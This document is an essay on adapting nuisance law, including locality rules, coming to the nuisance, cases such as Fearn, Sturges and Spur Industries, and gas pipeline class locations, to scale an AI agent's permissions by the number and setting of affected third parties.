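# Nuisance law as a model for limiting AI agents where many people are affected

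## What nuisance law does and what an AI agent's permissions are

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, changing code or driving, with little step-by-step human direction. Suppose an agent tidies up a small program that its owner wrote and nobody else uses, and removes a function that looked redundant. If the function turns out to matter, the owner loses an afternoon and restores the old version. Now suppose the agent follows the same instruction and removes the same function from a program that its owner publishes and thousands of strangers have built into their own websites and billing systems. Most of the loss now falls on people who never hired the agent and who may not learn of the change until their own systems stop working.

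Nuisance law is the branch of the common law that deals with activities that spoil other people's use of their land or of shared places, such as making smoke, stench or noise, or obstructing a road. Judges consider where the activity happens, who else is there and, in some courts, who arrived first. The question is whether an AI agent's freedom to act could sensibly depend on the same things.

The owner in both examples is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The strangers are third parties, which here means anyone affected by an agent's action who neither directs the agent nor agreed to the risk. Lawyers often use the term more narrowly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an American summary of the law on acting for others. In the Restatement, third parties are the people an agent interacts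 with, such as the hotel that takes the booking. The strangers who rely on the altered program have not interacted with the agent, so their position is closer to that of a household downwind of a factory.

An agent's permissions are the things it may do without asking. The agent's developer, its principal or the platform on which it acts sets them, usually based on who the principal is and what kind of action is involved. For example, an employee's agent may edit the employee's files but not the payroll, and may read web pages freely but must ask before it buys anything. Permissions do not normally depend on how many outsiders an action will affect.

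*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that there is little provision for outsiders affected by an agent's actions. The study examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which controls on an agent's actions a reader could identify. Thirty of the documents clearly described effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and have somebody review it, and it was a general paper on contestable AI, not an account of a working agent. These counts describe documentation rather than practice, since companies may have controls that they do not publish. The sample also favoured detailed documents, and the study reports no check by an independent second coder.

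Their discussion of code repositories fits the opening pair rather well. An agent's login credentials determine which files it can change, but not which files its task entitles it to change. A colleague whose file the agent altered can at least comment when the change is reviewed, but the documents rarely specify any right to a response or a remedy for people outside the review.

### Private and public nuisance

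A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use or enjoyment of land. Goldberg (2024), in *On Being a Nuisance*, gives the example of a city sewage plant whose smell and flies make the yards of nearby homes unusable. The interference ordinarily has to be persistent or physically damaging. A loud party every week is probably a nuisance, but one party that keeps a neighbour awake for a night is not. Whether an interference is unreasonable depends partly on local conditions. Only people with a legal interest in the affected land can sue.

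Trespass to land requires that a person or some visible, solid thing enter the land, and that whoever is responsible meant to enter or occupy that ground, even if they did not know it belonged to someone else. That person is then liable whether or not the entry did any harm. Nuisance does not require anything solid to cross the boundary, but the interference has to be serious enough to justify liability.

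The contrast with negligence matters more here. A negligence claim depends on whether the defendant took the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take, while a nuisance claim depends on how much the neighbour has to put up with. In Goldberg's example, a homeowner who has taken every reasonable precaution against vibrations from a basement workshop would defeat a negligence claim but could still lose in nuisance. This makes nuisance appealing as a model for AI agents. The agent that removed the function may have done competent work, with every available test passing. A negligence claim would probably fail for that reason, but an inquiry modelled on nuisance would begin with what happened to the people who depended on the program.

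A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right or comfort that the public or a class of people share. Obstructing a public road is a standard case, and Blackstone's eighteenth-century list also included gambling houses, stores of explosives and eavesdropping. Public nuisance is primarily a crime or regulatory offence. Officials can prosecute, or they can ask a civil court for an injunction, which is an order to stop or limit the activity. Some American states let private citizens seek such orders too. But an individual who wants compensation must show a "special injury", a harm different in kind from what everyone else suffered. So if ten thousand people suffer the same harm, there is a strong case for official action, but none of them can claim damages for that shared harm.

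In public nuisance law, the number of people affected matters mostly as a threshold. The New York offence, as Goldberg describes it, covers conditions that endanger the health or safety of a considerable number of persons. That wording doesn't make the duty any stricter when twenty thousand people are endangered than when two thousand are.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the two kinds of nuisance are related. William Prosser, a leading American scholar of tort (the law of civil wrongs), thought they shared little beyond the name. Goldberg replies that both involve breaking a norm of reciprocity, which leaves other people unable to securely make ordinary use of a space or resource, whether their own property or a public place. If Prosser was right, there is no single nuisance model to apply to AI agents, only a rule that protects landholders however few they are and a separate rule that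 protects the public but leaves most of its members unable to sue. Goldberg's account offers a single idea, but he ties it to physical spaces and resources, and it is at least doubtful that a software package qualifies. State high courts in the United States have also so far tended to be sceptical of extending public nuisance to claims against the makers of guns, lead paint and opioids, though some lower courts have been more receptive, which has helped to produce settlements worth billions of dollars.

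### The proposal and its two claims

The proposal is that a permission should allow an AI agent to do less as density rises, and that those who arrived earlier should get some protection. Density means the number of third parties exposed to an action, measured per unit of area in physical space or per action online. An agent that may freely rewrite its owner's private script would need approval to make the same edit to a program that thousands of users depend on. A delivery robot would have less freedom on a busy pavement than in an empty yard.

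That sentence makes one claim about how many people are affected and another about who was there first, and either could be right without the other. A platform could limit agents strictly by headcount and ignore who came first, or it could protect one long-standing user against a newly arrived agent without counting anybody. The two claims sometimes conflict. If the owner's agent was already making frequent, unannounced changes to the program before any stranger began to rely on it, the number of people affected is a reason to restrict the agent, but its priority is a reason to leave it alone, since the strangers chose to rely on a program it was already changing. Lawyers call that coming to the nuisance, which means moving next to an existing harmful activity and then complaining about it. If instead the users had been there for ten years and the agent for a month, numbers and priority would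 both favour the users.

The argument for counting people is that the same mistake does more damage when more people bear it, but it is less clear that the mistake stays the same as the numbers grow. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, complain that lawyers often use "scale" to mean just more of something, when a larger scale can bring new kinds of harm and benefit. If they are right, multiplying one person's expected loss by the number of people affected will give the wrong answer in some of the cases that matter most. Goldberg notes that noise which is a private nuisance in a residential suburb may not be one in a densely populated part of a city. Crowding in that case increases what neighbours have to tolerate, which is a difficulty for the proposal because it needs crowding to limit what an agent may do.

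Nuisance law and an agent's permissions also differ in timing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual remedies for externalities, the harms a decision imposes on outsiders. Liability makes the actor bear the cost afterwards, and regulation restricts the action in advance. Nuisance suits generally come after the interference has begun, when the neighbours can describe it to a judge. A permission applies before the agent acts, so whoever writes it has to estimate who will be exposed. Needing that estimate is a real disadvantage, but waiting for a lawsuit has one too, because the cause of the harm can be hard to trace. In the book's example, an agent places a harmful order, and the causes include a vendor's web page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the authority to place orders and the review cycle that let the order repeat.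 Without a good record of these causes, an injured outsider may not be able to establish whom to sue.

### Balkin's algorithmic nuisance

The nearest thing to a precursor is "algorithmic nuisance". Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, presented the idea in a lecture at Ohio State University in October 2016 and published it in 2017 as *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*. The title borrows from Isaac Asimov's stories, but Balkin's laws bind people and organisations, not robots. Under them, operators of robots, algorithms and AI agents owe good faith to their own customers and users. Private businesses also have duties to the general public. The central one is not to be an algorithmic nuisance, which means they should not use their advantages in information and computing power to push the burdens of their activities onto everyone else. Balkin repeatedly compares this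 to pollution.

Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, applies the idea to applicants for jobs, credit or mortgages. Applicants have no contract yet with the firm whose algorithm scores them, so the duties a firm owes its customers do not protect them. A business with few places to fill can reasonably use a model that turns away many suitable people but rarely lets an unsuitable one through. But when many firms do this, and import one another's scores to save money, the disadvantage to the people whom the models mark as risky accumulates, even if nobody is careless.

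This is why Balkin used nuisance as a model. His 2017 article, now available in an authorised Portuguese translation, Balkin (2024), *As Três Leis da Robótica na Era do Big Data*, argues first that an algorithm has no intentions, so it is pointless to look for malice in the program and attribute it to the operator. Its effect on other people can be judged instead. Second, the harm is a matter of degree. It may be hard to find a neutral baseline for judging whether a scoring system is discriminatory, and it is more useful to ask whether its operator has imposed too much unjustified harm on outsiders. Third, the harm builds up as many firms and public bodies each add their judgements to a person's digital record. Balkin links this to the amount of an activity. A business can take due care and still cause too much harm because it does so much of the activity, and algorithms make decisions so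 cheap that organisations make far more of them.

Balkin says outright that these are not nuisances in the traditional common-law sense, since they need not involve anyone's land. He also does not propose that an operator's freedom should shrink as the number of exposed people grows. His idea concerns social costs, and a heavy cost to a few hundred people could outweigh a trivial cost to a million. The size of the affected group matters to him chiefly in distinguishing private from public nuisance. When costs spread across an indefinite population, the state has to decide whether to sue or regulate.

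Balkin gives no weight to arrival order either, although one passage is relevant to it. He grants that both parties contribute to a conflict, and that people might reduce the harm by exposing less of their lives to algorithmic judgement. He then largely dismisses the point, because people cannot easily stop looking for work, housing or medical care. A rule for agents that strongly favoured whoever came first would have the same problem. Many people depend on a widely used program without having meaningfully chosen it, so it would be odd to treat them like someone who moved next door to an existing nuisance.

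There is no developed literature on this exact proposal, so any test of it has to draw on court cases and safety rules made for other purposes. Needham comes close in *Beyond Geography*, arguing that judges should consider extending nuisance to "virtual neighbours" who have never met in person, but the disputes it considers are between human beings. Work on AI agents more often starts from agency law. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it as a guide to when the designers and deployers of agents should be liable, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that agency law already stops a principal from keeping the gains of an agent's dealings while disowning the harm. The reason given is that third parties would otherwise refuse to deal with agents, but that reason does not apply to people who never had the chance to refuse.

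According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), any remedy for those people lies in the common law. Its list of unsettled questions for cases with several agents covers negligence, agency and vicarious liability (responsibility for someone else's wrong), but not nuisance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves it to legal scholars and regulators to decide how far existing doctrines extend to agents, including where many individually reasonable actions add up to a harm with no decisive contributor. This gap could become large. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a future in which agents, perhaps billions of them, obey every existing law and still do serious damage together.

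## How the surroundings set the standard of conduct

A judge hearing a private nuisance claim has to decide whether the interference is substantial and whether it is unreasonable. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Crosstex North Texas Pipeline, L.P. v. Andrew Gardiner and Shannon Gardiner*, decided in 2016, separates these two questions with unusual care. A gas company had put a compressor station across a country road from a family's ranch. The station had four diesel engines, each bigger than a mobile home, and at least one typically ran day and night. Witnesses compared the noise to a locomotive or a jet. The company fitted mufflers, partly enclosed the engines and built sound walls, but left the side facing the ranch until last.

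The interference must be substantial rather than trivial, which depends on how bad it is, how long it lasts and how often it recurs. If the noise passes that threshold, the court considers whether its effect would be unreasonable for people of ordinary sensibilities. The Texas court rejected the company's argument that the ranchers also had to show that the company had used its own land unreasonably. But a nuisance in this sense is only a type of injury. To make the company pay, the ranchers still had to prove that it had caused the noise intentionally, negligently or through an abnormally dangerous activity. Under a rule for AI agents built on the Texas model, proof that strangers had suffered too much would likewise not be enough to make the agent's principal liable.

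Because nuisance law judges harm by ordinary sensibilities, people can suffer real losses and still have no claim. In *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), a tenant stored delicate paper in a warehouse, and heat rising from the defendant's cellar damaged it. The heat would not have harmed ordinary paper or troubled an ordinary business, so the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. The principle is still good law in England, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023). Similarly, someone online might have a home-made script that reads a forum's pages and breaks whenever a moderator's agent rewords a heading. Ordinary readers would hardly notice the new heading, and nobody could run a forum if the owner of every such script could block these changes.

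What counts as ordinary can change, though. Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, a chapter of an American property law textbook, mentions a 1982 Wisconsin decision that let the owner of a solar-heated house proceed with a nuisance claim, even though American law generally gives no one a right to light that crosses a neighbor's land. Similarly, a script that looks unusual today may be how most members read the forum in two years.

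### Balancing and ordinary use

American courts often use the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, to decide what is unreasonable. Section 822 covers intentional and unreasonable invasions of a neighbour's use of land. Under section 826, an intentional invasion is unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct, or if the harm is serious and the person causing it could afford to compensate everyone similarly affected and still carry on. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* (Keating, 2012) explains that the second test applies to harm that is worth causing but wrong to leave uncompensated.

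Section 827 lists what makes the harm grave: its extent and character, the social value of the activity it disrupts, how well that activity suits the area, and how hard it would be for the victim to avoid the harm. Section 828 lists what counts in favour of the conduct: its social value, how well it suits the area, and how impractical it would be to prevent the harm. The surroundings therefore affect both sides of the balance. Neither list includes the number of neighbours, although a court could consider it when estimating the extent of the harm.

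In *Sans v. Ramsey Golf & Country Club* (1959), reprinted by Open Casebook, a New Jersey family complained about golfers using two tees behind their house. By the club's own attendance figures, players made about 460 trips along the path there on a busy weekend day. The court ordered the club to move the tees. This would replace an attractive water hole with an ordinary one, which the judges considered a small loss compared with the family's peace. The same golf traffic might have been tolerable elsewhere. The judges said the case would have been very different if the house had stood beside an independent, existing golf course, but a developer had sold this estate as a place to live, with golf as one of its amenities.

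Complying with the authorities' requirements does not rule out a nuisance either. In a New Mexico case on NMOneSource, the state's legal database, the owners of a plant showed that they had tried to reduce its effects and had met the requirements of the city council and the environmental regulator. The court answered that they were arguing as if the claim were for negligence. A principal who argued that its agent had followed every platform rule would get a similar answer.

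English law takes a different approach, which the UK Supreme Court restated in *Fearn*. Tate Modern, a London art museum, opened a public viewing gallery about 34 metres from a block of flats with glass walls. At least half a million people visited it each year, and many looked into the flats, took photographs or waved. Five leaseholders sued. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, had no doubt that the intrusion was substantial. He then considered whether the museum was making a "common and ordinary use" of its land, a test from Bamford v Turnley (1862), a dispute about brick kilns. Neighbours must put up with whatever is necessary for the ordinary use of land and houses, provided that people show proper consideration for those around them. Tenants in poorly soundproofed flats who could hear each other's televisions, quarrels and love-making therefore had no claim against one another.

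The majority held that inviting the public to admire the view was not an ordinary use, even for a museum in a built-up part of London. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, two of the five judges dissented. They preferred a standard of objective reasonableness informed by the locality, and would have upheld the trial judge's decision for the museum.

Although the gallery's half a million visitors far outnumbered the five leaseholders, a majority of the judges held that its public benefit could affect the choice of remedy but could not excuse the wrong. American courts are more generous to useful activities because they weigh an activity's value when deciding whether it is a nuisance at all. That could favour an agent that saves its principal and others a great deal of work. The English test does not require a court to value the agent's work, but it works badly for new kinds of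 activity because it depends on what is common and ordinary. Almost nothing agents do will meet that standard when they first arrive somewhere, though almost all of it may once everybody has one.

### Belgrave Square and Bermondsey

Whether a use of land is ordinary depends on the place. The best-known authority is *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), which Lord Leggatt retold in *Fearn*. Dr Sturges, a physician in Wimpole Street in London, built a consulting room at the end of his garden. The room shared a wall with the kitchen of Mr Bridgman, a confectioner, who pounded ingredients with two large pestles and mortars fixed against it. The noise and vibration seriously disturbed the doctor, who sued and won, even though the confectioner had been there first.

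Bridgman's lawyer had warned that a win for the doctor would let anyone build a house among the tanneries of Bermondsey and shut them down. Lord Justice Thesiger replied that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, a grand residential address, would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey. Where a locality is devoted to a particular trade, carried on in an established way that is not a public nuisance, a court may find that the trade is not a private wrong. Wimpole Street, by contrast, was mainly residential, and many of the professionals who lived there, including doctors, worked from home.

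Steel (2017), in *The Locality Principle in Private Nuisance*, explains that judges define a locality by its established pattern of use, such as residential, industrial or mixed, and that two or three adjoining streets can be enough to make one. Judges leave unlawful uses out of the pattern. Steel argues that they must also leave out interference that the neighbours could easily avoid, so that a cluster of factories with wasteful disposal methods cannot make a stench acceptable if a minor precaution would have reduced it. The kind of interference matters as well as its level, so horses stabled behind a town house may be a nuisance even if they are no louder than the children next door.

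The locality rule does not extend to physical damage. In St Helen's Smelting Co v Tipping (1865), acid from a copper works harmed the trees on a country estate near a dirty industrial town. The House of Lords upheld the owner's damages. Lord Westbury distinguished material injury to property from personal discomfort, and only discomfort depends on the character of the place. The distinction applies fairly well to agents. Extra notifications, clutter and slower pages are discomforts, and users of a busy service may have to put up with more of them. An agent that deletes a stranger's records causes something closer to material injury, which is not excused because the service was busy.

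### More neighbours, more latitude

In *Crosstex*, the Supreme Court of Texas cites older Texas decisions that dismiss some complaints as part of living in cities and towns. The reason for allowing more in crowded places determines how far this undermines a density limit for agents.

Steel develops an explanation from the legal theorist Allan Beever, based on the burden of avoiding interference. If the law allowed everyone to send up to 30 decibels of noise onto a neighbour's land, people in the country, where houses are far apart, could be very loud without exceeding the limit. In a city, the same limit might stop people from washing up or watching television. Everyone there needs to make some noise to use their home at all, and would be worse off if nobody could. The same principle therefore permits different levels of noise in the two places because the distances between houses differ.

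This argument depends on the neighbours being in roughly the same position. Each makes noise, each hears it, and all would find it hard to keep quiet. The strangers who rely on a widely used program impose nothing comparable on the agent that edits it. Restraint may also be easy for the agent, which can often wait an hour for a maintainer's approval. So the extra latitude people get in a crowded city does little to justify an agent's unapproved edits to a popular program. It would do more if all the users ran agents that disturbed each other about equally and could not easily stop. Rejecting this argument for latitude does not show that agents should have less of it when more people are affected.

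Steel also shows that the cost of avoidance explains only part of the rule. The law expects people in an industrial district to put up with more than people in a residential one, even when the two districts are equally crowded and their houses are equally hard to insulate.

In *Puritan Holding Co. v. Holloschitz* (1975), another case in Open Casebook, the defendant had abandoned a building on West 93rd Street in Manhattan, and derelicts had taken it over. The judge awarded $30,000 to the owner of a renovated apartment building nearly opposite for its loss of value. He said an abandoned building might not be a nuisance in some deteriorating neighbourhoods, but owners in this one were trying to improve the housing. His decision depended on whether the street was improving or declining, and the judgment does not say how many people lived there.

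### Numbers in public nuisance

Judges have had to consider how many people must be affected for a nuisance to be public. In Attorney-General v PYA Quarries (1957), blasting at a quarry sent dust, vibration and stones over the surrounding area. The quarry company argued that this was at most a private nuisance to some householders, but the English Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Romer said that a nuisance is public if it materially affects the comfort and convenience of a class of people, and that whether there are enough of them to form a class is a question of fact in each case.

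Lord Justice Denning declined to say how many people a nuisance must affect to be public. His test was whether the nuisance was so widespread or so indiscriminate that no single person should have to take responsibility for stopping it. Blocking a footpath that only one or two households use can therefore be a public nuisance, because it shuts out anyone who might want to walk there.

The American rule, in section 821B of the Restatement, lists circumstances that may make an interference with a public right unreasonable. One is a significant effect on public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience. Others are that a statute forbids the conduct, or that it has a long-lasting effect on the public right which the person responsible knows or should know about. Under the official commentary, harming a large number of landowners is not enough to create a public nuisance. Polluting a stream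 so that a hundred riverside owners cannot use the water is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, but it may become one if it kills the fish in a navigable stream and so deprives the whole community of them.

The number of people who use something is therefore only part of the evidence that it belongs to the public. Software that anyone may download partly resembles Denning's footpath. If that comparison holds, an agent should be careful with a public package even when few people currently use it, and a rule based only on the current number of users would not require that care.

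### Whose expectations the rule protects

The remark about Belgrave Square is often quoted as an example of judicial snootiness, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors. Lord Leggatt replied in *Fearn* that Thesiger was discussing a hypothetical about tanneries, and never suggested that the inhabitants of a smart district deserve more protection than those of a poor one. That is a fair reading of *Sturges*, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Steel notes that courts have sometimes distinguished between residential areas by their "class", and the Manhattan court gave protection to an improving street that it might have denied to a declining one. Goldberg acknowledges that established groups have used nuisance law to keep out people they considered undesirable, although he cites historical research suggesting that judges helped them less than one might have expected.

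The better defence of the locality rule is that it protects settled expectations. People choose where to live or open a business partly by looking at what is already there. The rule gives residents some assurance that a factory will not move in, and it prevents one new householder from demanding money to let the tanners carry on. Keating, quoted by Steel, argues that normal use is a natural basis for equal rights because similar activities tend to be compatible.

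Steel accepts some of this but notes that many people cannot afford to choose between districts, so the existence of quieter ones is little help to them. He concludes that the rule is unjustified to the extent that it makes people bear, without compensation, significant burdens beyond those that a direct comparison of the two neighbours' activities would require. This seems right, and it applies to agents too. Patients do not usually choose a hospital for its record system, so staying with one is weak evidence of how much disruption they accept. Members of a neglected forum may be used to spam without having agreed to more of it. Steel's exclusion of easily avoidable interference would help them, since an agent can easily avoid posting spam.

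### A trading venue, a hospital and a hobby forum

Suppose an agent can post or change something a hundred times a minute. On an electronic trading venue, thousands of participants may see each order, but they came to trade, many of them use automated systems themselves, and placing and withdrawing orders quickly is normal within the venue's limits. On a hobby forum with three hundred members, posting at that rate would bury every conversation. In a hospital system, a change to a medication record may affect only one patient, but even one unapproved change could well be too many.

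A rule based on density alone would be strictest on the trading venue and most relaxed in the hospital, which is backwards. The rule also needs to account for the type of setting. The setting would determine which actions are ordinary and how much disturbance people there can be expected to accept. Density could then matter within a setting. On the forum, for instance, an agent might be free to tidy a thread that five people follow but need approval to edit the rules that every member reads.

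Nuisance law is least helpful for hospitals. Many patients are unusually vulnerable, which would count against them under *Robinson v Kilvert*. Steel imagines ten thousand people with an extreme sensitivity to exhaust fumes who buy an island to live on together. He thinks the law might reasonably give them extra protection there, but he knows of no case that has used the locality principle in this way. A permission rule for hospitals would have to go further than the courts have and treat patients' vulnerability as normal for the place.

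"Hospital" is also too broad a category. A hospital's system might include visiting hours, a staff rota and medication records, each of which would need its own standard. A forum might have a section for testing bots, where a flood of automated posts would bother nobody. In nuisance law, two ends of one street may count as different localities, and in Lawrence v Fen Tigers (2014) one judge accepted that an established football stadium could affect how much noise its neighbours must tolerate, even in a residential area.

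Somebody has to draw these boundaries, and an agent has to be able to apply them in seconds. Crawford argues in *The Tort of Nuisance* that *Fearn* was wrong for a related reason. Property law is easy to apply, he says, because strangers can see from a physical boundary what they may not do, without asking how the owner uses the land. Once liability for looking out of a window depends on what is ordinary, neighbours will find it harder to settle their disputes without going to court. The objection is stronger for agents than for museums, because an agent may face the question thousands of times a day.

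A platform could reduce the problem by labelling its settings in advance, much as a planning authority designates land for housing or industry, so that the agent only has to read the label. But Steel reports that in *Lawrence* the Supreme Court gave planning permission little weight in deciding the character of a locality, and a platform's labels go out of date. For example, a forum that its owner labelled for testing bots may since have become a support group, and an agent that relied on the label would treat its members as if they had come to watch the bots.

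## Who was there first

Someone who joins a forum full of bots seems to have less to complain about than someone whose quiet forum later filled with them. Courts have been slow to accept this. English judges mostly ignore who arrived first when deciding whether something is a nuisance, American judges give it some weight, and legislatures have sometimes made it decisive in farming areas.

### From no defence to immunity

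The best-known English case is *Miller v Jackson* (1977). A village club in County Durham had played cricket on a small ground for about seventy years when a builder put up houses along its edge. Mr and Mrs Miller bought one, and balls kept landing in their garden. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane thought it unjust that someone could build a house beside an innocent pastime and so turn it into a nuisance. But he was bound by *Sturges v Bridgman*, in which the doctor defeated a confectioner who had been there first, so he found for the Millers even though the club had been there before them. The Court of Appeal still refused to stop the cricket and awarded £400 instead. One of the judges who refused the injunction gave weight to the fact that the couple had bought the house knowing about the game.

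The UK's highest court confirmed the rule in Coventry v Lawrence (2014), also known as Lawrence v Fen Tigers. Katherine Lawrence and Raymond Shields had bought a bungalow in Suffolk about three decades after speedway racing began at a nearby stadium. The bungalow was about 850 yards from the stadium, according to the press summary for the UK Supreme Court's *Coventry and others (Respondents) v Lawrence and another (Appellants) (No 2)* (2014). The court unanimously held that the noise was a nuisance and restored the trial judge's injunction, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) reports, but the order stayed on hold because the house had burned down and had not yet been rebuilt.

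Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, confined the rule to buyers who use their property for essentially the same purpose as its owners did before the noise began. The bungalow had always been a home, so he did not need to go further. But he thought there was a better case for rejecting a claim from someone who builds on her land, or changes its use, and then complains of noise that had troubled nobody before. This exception would cover only noise, smells and other interference with the senses, and only if the activity was lawful, carried out reasonably and no worse than when the claimant made the change.

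There is good reason not to make priority a complete defence. If it were, a noisy business could in effect take rights over the empty field next door by making noise before anyone built there, and the field's owner would get nothing in return.

Under section 840D of the Restatement (Second) of Torts in the United States, buying or improving land beside an existing nuisance does not by itself defeat the owner's claim, but a court may consider it as one factor. The New Jersey golf case, which Open Casebook reprints, shows how little this factor can count. Club members built one of the two disputed tees in 1948, a year before the Sans family bought their first lot, and the club argued that the family had accepted the annoyance by moving in. The judges gave more weight to the sales brochure, whose picture of the course showed no tee on the family's side of the lake, and to how much play had increased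 since the family moved in.

Right-to-farm laws protect the earlier activity far more strongly. Every American state has one in some form. In the Kansas statute, which Open Casebook quotes in part, the legislature declared that nuisance suits by people moving into farming areas force land out of farming too early. The statute protects farming that follows good practice and was there before the surrounding non-farm uses, unless the farming substantially harms public health and safety. A protected farmer can also expand within reason without losing the protection, so neighbours may have to put up with more farming activity than when they arrived.

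### The feedlot and the retirement city

In *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court of Arizona gave the newcomer what it wanted while still protecting the business that was there first. People had farmed the area, about 14 miles west of Phoenix, since around 1911. Two businesses opened cattle feedlots there in 1956, and by 1959 there were 25 cattle pens or dairies within seven miles. In May 1959, the property developer Del Webb began planning Sun City, a retirement community, on some 20,000 acres of farmland. The company paid $750 an acre, considerably less than land close to Phoenix cost.

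The first homes were about two and a half miles from the cattle, and Webb did not consider the smell a problem. Spur bought the feedlots in 1960 and by 1962 had expanded them from 35 acres to 114. Webb kept building south. A Webb vice president testified that buyers' reluctance had become a serious problem by about 1963, and agreed that the plan had been to keep building south until that resistance stopped them. By the end of 1967, Webb's land reached Olive Avenue, and Spur's was within 500 feet of the avenue on the other side.

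Webb sued, saying that it had more than 1,300 lots it could not sell for homes. Spur was then feeding between 20,000 and 30,000 cattle, and 30,000 cattle produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day. The judges accepted that Spur managed its feedlot well, but flies and smell still reached the southern part of Sun City, where some residents could not enjoy the outdoor life that Webb had advertised.

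Arizona law declared any breeding place for disease-carrying insects in a "populous" area a public nuisance, so Spur's business had become one largely because people had moved near it. The court upheld the injunction, but said it would have felt justified in refusing to help if only Webb had been harmed, because Webb had come to the nuisance. Webb won because of the residents, who were not parties to the case. But because Webb had brought them there and could have foreseen the effect on Spur, it had to pay a reasonable amount towards the cost of moving or closing the feedlot. A newspaper report headlined "Feedlot move must be paid by Del Webb" is available online from the Del Webb Sun Cities Museum (2024).

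Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, two American legal scholars, described the same arrangement in an article published that year. They pointed out that the usual list of outcomes omitted one in which the neighbours can stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter.

The court limited its ruling to developers who foreseeably bring a population into a farming or industrial area. If Spur had opened its feedlot on the outskirts of a city and the city had grown towards it, Spur would have had to bear the cost itself. Youngtown, another retirement community, dated from 1954, two years before the feedlots. The court still thought its residents would be entitled to damages at most, because they lived further from the smell than those in southern Sun City.

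### Why the newcomer should sometimes pay

Economists have analysed coming to the nuisance since at least Wittman's *First Come, First Served* (1980). To illustrate the main point, suppose a builder can put homes beside an existing feedlot or, for 30 more, on another site. Once the homes are beside the feedlot, leaving it there costs the residents 120, while moving it costs 80. Moving the feedlot is then the better choice, but building on the other site in the first place would have cost only 30.

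If the builder can get an injunction for free, the feedlot's owner pays 80 and the builder saves 30 by choosing the wrong site, an avoidable net loss of 50. A judge could easily miss this because the homes already exist by the time the case reaches court. The only remaining comparison is between 80 and 120, so ordering the feedlot to move looks right.

If the builder has to pay the 80, as in Spur, the other site becomes cheaper for the builder as well, so the builder chooses it. Any payment above 30 would have the same effect, but if the court awarded only 20, the builder would still choose the site near the feedlot.

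If the feedlot were immune, this builder would also go elsewhere, because homes beside it would be worth 120 less. The two rules lead to different results when the land beside the feedlot is especially useful. If building elsewhere cost 150, it would be best to put the homes beside the feedlot and move the cattle. When the newcomer can force the move by paying for it, the builder pays 80 and the cattle are moved. When the feedlot is immune, somebody has to persuade its owner to sell, and if the builder has already sold the homes, thousands of residents would have to agree on an offer and collect the money.

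This assumes that the feedlot's owner could not have avoided the conflict more cheaply. Suppose that when the feedlot opened, a site further out would have cost only 10 more, and anyone could see that the city would grow towards the feedlot. The owner should have chosen the further site, but had no reason to spend the extra 10 if they expected compensation for moving later. This is a good argument for the Arizona court's exception for feedlots on the edge of a growing city.

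Pitchford and Snyder (2003), in *Coming to the Nuisance*, examine why the parties cannot simply settle this by agreement. In their model, the first to arrive has to decide how much to invest before knowing who the neighbour will be, so the two cannot bargain beforehand. Who gets the legal right therefore affects how well off everyone ends up. *Property Rights and Incomplete Contracts*, which uses the same kind of model, gives conditions under which protecting the first arrival is best, but finds that giving the right to the second can sometimes produce more total benefit. Innes (2009), in *Coming to the Nuisance*, builds on this work by allowing the existing business to move away when a new resident appears, which is closer to what happened in Arizona.

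Protecting first arrivals also gives people a reason to arrive too early. *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* uses the example of free student tickets to a college football game. If the team is popular, students queue before dawn and spend hours they could have used for something else. Similarly, a farmer who expects a town to grow nearby might open a feedlot years before anyone needs the beef. If running it at a loss until then costs 50, and the town later pays 80 to have it moved, the farmer gains 30 and nobody else gains anything from the early start. If several farmers were competing, each would try to open a little sooner than the rest, until the losses from opening early used up most of the 80.

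### Gas pipelines, where later arrivals tighten the limit

American gas pipeline rules do almost the opposite of right-to-farm laws. When people build houses beside a pipeline, its operator may have to reduce the pressure, even if the pipeline had crossed empty country for forty years.

Regulators sort pipelines into four location classes. According to eCFR's *Class locations* (2026), part of the online federal regulations, operators count the buildings meant for human occupancy within 220 yards on either side of any continuous mile of pipe. Each flat in a block counts as a separate building. A pipe is also in Class 3 if it lies within 100 yards of a building, or a place such as a playground, that at least 20 people occupy five days a week for ten weeks of the year. The rule therefore also counts people who gather near the pipe but don't live there.

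The class determines a design factor, which goes into the formula for the highest pressure a steel pipe may be designed for. eCFR's *Pipe Design* (2026) gives it as:

P = (2St / D) × F × E × T

S is the steel's yield strength, the stress at which it begins to deform permanently. t is the wall thickness, D is the outside diameter, and F is the design factor. E allows for weaknesses along the pipe's seam and T for high temperatures, and both equal 1 for a seamless pipe carrying gas at up to 250°F.

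Take a 24-inch pipe with a wall 0.375 inches thick, made of steel with a yield strength of 52,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Without the design factor, the formula gives 2 × 52,000 × 0.375 / 24, or 1,625 psi. The design factor then reduces this according to the surroundings:

| Class | Surroundings | Design factor | Design pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or fewer buildings | 0.72 | 1,170 psi |
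| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 0.60 | 975 psi |
| 3 | 46 or more buildings, or a regular gathering place | 0.50 | 812.5 psi |
| 4 | Mostly buildings of four or more storeys | 0.40 | 650 psi |

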